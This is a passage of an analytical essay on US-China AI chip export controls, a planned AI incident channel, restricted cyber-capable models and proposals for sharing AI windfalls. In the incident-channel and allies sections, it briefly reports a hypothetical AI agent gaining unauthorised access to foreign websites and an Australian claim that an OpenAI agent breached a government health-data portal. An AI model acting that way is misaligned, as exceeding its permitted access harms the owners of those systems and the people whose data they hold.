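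Few of the chips arrived at first, partly because Beijing did not want them. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the ten approved companies had held back after guidance from Chinese officials, who wanted them to buy Chinese chips and reportedly worried that chips routed through the United States might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company announced on 17 November that it had stopped, without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China.

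A day earlier the Commerce Department had moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around its controls by renting chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the new rule a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. One H200 counts as about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips, while the largest AI data centres contain well over 100,000.

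Officials give differing reasons for these decisions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export controls, said that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had a more strategic motive. They hoped access to older American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must keep their "substantial lead" because they protect the country from foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) justifies the November rule on national security grounds.

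Some of the January conditions make more sense as ways to earn money from a rival while keeping it behind than as security measures. A tariff does not make a chip less useful to an army, and the export limit rises with American sales, regardless of how the Chinese military might use the chips. Trump has suggested he might treat Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips the same way, selling them to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the best chips double in performance every two years, each chip China bought would be half to about a third as fast as the newest American one.

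The controls leave China its property and safety but restrict one of its means of catching up, so they move the gap from tolerable towards severe. China can still bargain, because it dominates the supply of several minerals that American industry needs. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. After the rule on remote access, its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump reportedly put off tougher limits on chips before he visited China that week, and told reporters it was a bad time to insult his hosts.

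His restraint may not last. On 29 November the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, as Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports. Chinese analysts in the same article, which comes from state media, expect that a long halt in H200 sales would speed up the switch to domestic chips. If they are right, the controls will reduce US influence over China.

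### Talks about accidents

The two governments also discuss dangers they share. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, both sides announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and further exchanges about risks and benefits, the next due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

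The channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in the other country. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

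In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the session planned for that month took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved. That would go further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only Bessent's account, and it does not define a major operation or describe a way to check compliance. In its own summary, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's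 best option to contain chip row*.

These talks are weak evidence that the United States would share its gains, because warning its rival about a runaway program would not reduce its lead. They are better evidence that the two governments do not yet believe they are in a total war, since a government that did would be reluctant to report its own accidents to its rival.

### Friends, customers and restricted models

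In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, only to "select partners" through Project Glasswing. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. OpenAI has also restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra.

Safety is a convincing reason for limiting access to Mythos, since defenders need time to fix their software. Anthropic also withheld it from most Americans, so nationality cannot have been the main test. People outside the programme still benefited, since a repaired browser is safer for users in every country. But a foreign bank that ran its own software had to wait while the partners searched theirs for flaws.

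People abroad can see the same restriction as a threat. One Chinese analyst compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounted a machine gun. Anthropic draws its own lesson about competition, which is that Beijing could have used such a model to break into American infrastructure if a Chinese laboratory had built it first. Both reactions are reasonable, because the capability that lets a partner repair its systems would also let a government attack someone else's. A better sign of Anthropic's motives would be whether it offers the model more widely once the repairs are done, including to its partners' competitors.

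American chip policy sorts friendly countries more openly. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the requirement also covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals among approved organisations. It adds that chip designers based in Israel, a close American ally, cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless they already have separate approval.

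The government says it requires the licences because Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, which explains why Malaysia needs them and Britain does not. It explains less well why companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five countries. American firms may be easier to police, but the exemption also gives them an advantage over a Malaysian competitor that wants to build the same data centre. But the rule also formally cancelled a Biden administration plan that would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled exports of the most advanced models. Washington had never enforced that plan, so most allies keep the fairly easy access they already had.

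A leader's accidents can also harm its allies. Australia says that an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for health data. Australia has no frontier AI project of its own, and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing would not require anyone to warn Australia.

### Countries without a project

Most of the world has no AI project for the leaders to restrict. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, high-income countries have 17% of the world's people but produced 87% of notable AI models, about 33 times as many per person as everyone else. They also received 91% of the venture capital. The United Nations trade agency, UNCTAD, reported in 2025 that the United States had about a third of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance. The UN's telecommunications agency estimated that 2.2 billion people were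 offline that year, so even a free chatbot would not reach them.

The United States and China both offer other countries help with AI, mainly by selling it to them. In July 2025 Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to finished applications, with public finance for some of the deals. The same month China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and promised to share its experience and products with poorer countries. Drexel thinks China is better placed to build AI infrastructure for developing countries, because its prices are lower and it has faced similar conditions at home. He also warns that the "smart city" systems China sells include surveillance tools.

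Customers benefit while the United States and China compete to supply AI, because a government that dislikes one country's terms can ask the other for an offer.

Open-weight models come closest to a gift. DeepSeek has released the weights of its V4-Pro, and free software lets developers run the model on Huawei's chips, so a university in Kenya could use it without permission from the US or Chinese government, provided it had the hardware and electricity. Companies have selfish reasons to release weights, since a developer that trails the leader can gain users and outside help by giving away a model it could not sell for much. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, but its claim fits their incentives, since a company that catches up has more to lose by giving its work away.

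Developers also have a safety reason to stop releasing models for download. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model. A leader could therefore close its models because they were dangerous, profitable, or both, and a poor country would lose access whatever the reason.

### Pledges to share the winnings

The best-developed proposal for companies to share their profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford published in 2020. Before anyone had won the race, a company would sign a contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative technology could explain them. The share would rise as the company's profits grew relative to world output. Under one illustrative schedule, the company would give away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20%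 of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher.

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $3 trillion in a year.

1. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion.
2. It owes 1% of the next $1,080 billion, or $10.8 billion.
3. It owes 20% of the remaining $1,800 billion, or $360 billion.

The total is about $371 billion, or 12% of its profits. Divided equally, this would give everyone in the world about $45, but it would be much more useful if the poorest received most of it.

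O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies might agree because the promise costs little when they make it. If a company expected a 1% chance of owing that sum once, in twenty years, and discounted the future at 10% a year, the obligation would cost it about $550 million today. The clause could also make a race safer by lowering enmity.

The contract has two weaknesses. A company that spent all its income on new data centres, as the leader does in Sytsma's model to widen its lead, might report little profit. The recipients would also need a court that could still make the company pay. No leading AI company is publicly known to have signed such a clause.

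OpenAI once had a stronger commitment. When it created a profit-making company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps belonged to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

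The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI does fairly well and much worse if it wins enormously. Suppose investors had put in $50 billion with an average cap of 20 times, so that they could take at most $1 trillion. (The table leaves out employees' shares and the foundation's right to extra ones.)

| Value of the company | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
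|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

OpenAI designed its cap on investors' returns for an extreme windfall, but dropped it before one arose, when it needed investors who wanted normal shares. A promise about a distant windfall can fail this way without anyone breaking a contract, because the parties can agree to change it and the people who would have benefited have no vote.

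All of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. The table compares these commitments with an ordinary tax.

| Commitment | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The fund or charity named in the contract, if a company signed one |
| OpenAI's former profit cap | The non-profit, until it accepted shares instead |
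| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | The foundation, as an owner; the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act if it neglects its charitable purpose |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Probably nobody, unless the founders put it into binding gift agreements |
| American corporation tax | The United States government |

The foundation's shares are the most solid of the voluntary commitments, because the foundation already owns them. But its directors choose how to spend the money, and a farmer in Malawi, for example, could not sue for part of it. When the change took effect, nearly all of the directors also sat on the company's board.

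Tax is far more dependable. At the current federal rate of 21%, the company with $3 trillion in profits would owe up to $630 billion, considerably more than under the Windfall Clause. All of it would go to the American government, which has made no binding promise to share a windfall from AI with foreigners. The obligations enforceable today therefore protect Americans much better than they protect anyone else.

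### What a larger lead might change

The best American models are only months ahead of their rivals, so nobody has yet been able to treat others as a dominant power could. The United States also has practical reasons for restraint. It needs Chinese minerals, its chip companies want Chinese customers, and both governments want to preserve a trade truce. Those reasons could weaken if the gap became severe, so the United States may be treating China more gently now than it would then.

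On the other hand, Washington restricts chip sales because China is close behind, and a government that felt safe might relax. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200, a chip that was no longer the best, gives this some support. But he offered China older technology at a price, and a leader could keep doing that indefinitely without letting its rival catch up.

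The treatment of countries that already cannot compete may be a better guide to how the winners would treat the losers. The leading companies and governments have mostly sold these countries products, given away some models and left their poorest people out. This suggests that the winners would be more likely to neglect the losers than to conquer them. But this is uncertain, because today's AI industry has little use for most of these countries' land or energy, and a much larger industry might have a use for both.

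American policy has also changed too often to forecast with confidence. Under one president, the government blocked the H20, allowed it, allowed the H200 and then restricted rented chips in less than two years. Countries behind the leader are safer relying on what they already have than on being treated well, though some possessions are more secure than others. Nobody can recall a model that a country has downloaded, but under the November rule, a data centre abroad that already has American chips may need Washington's permission before it starts renting them to a Chinese company.
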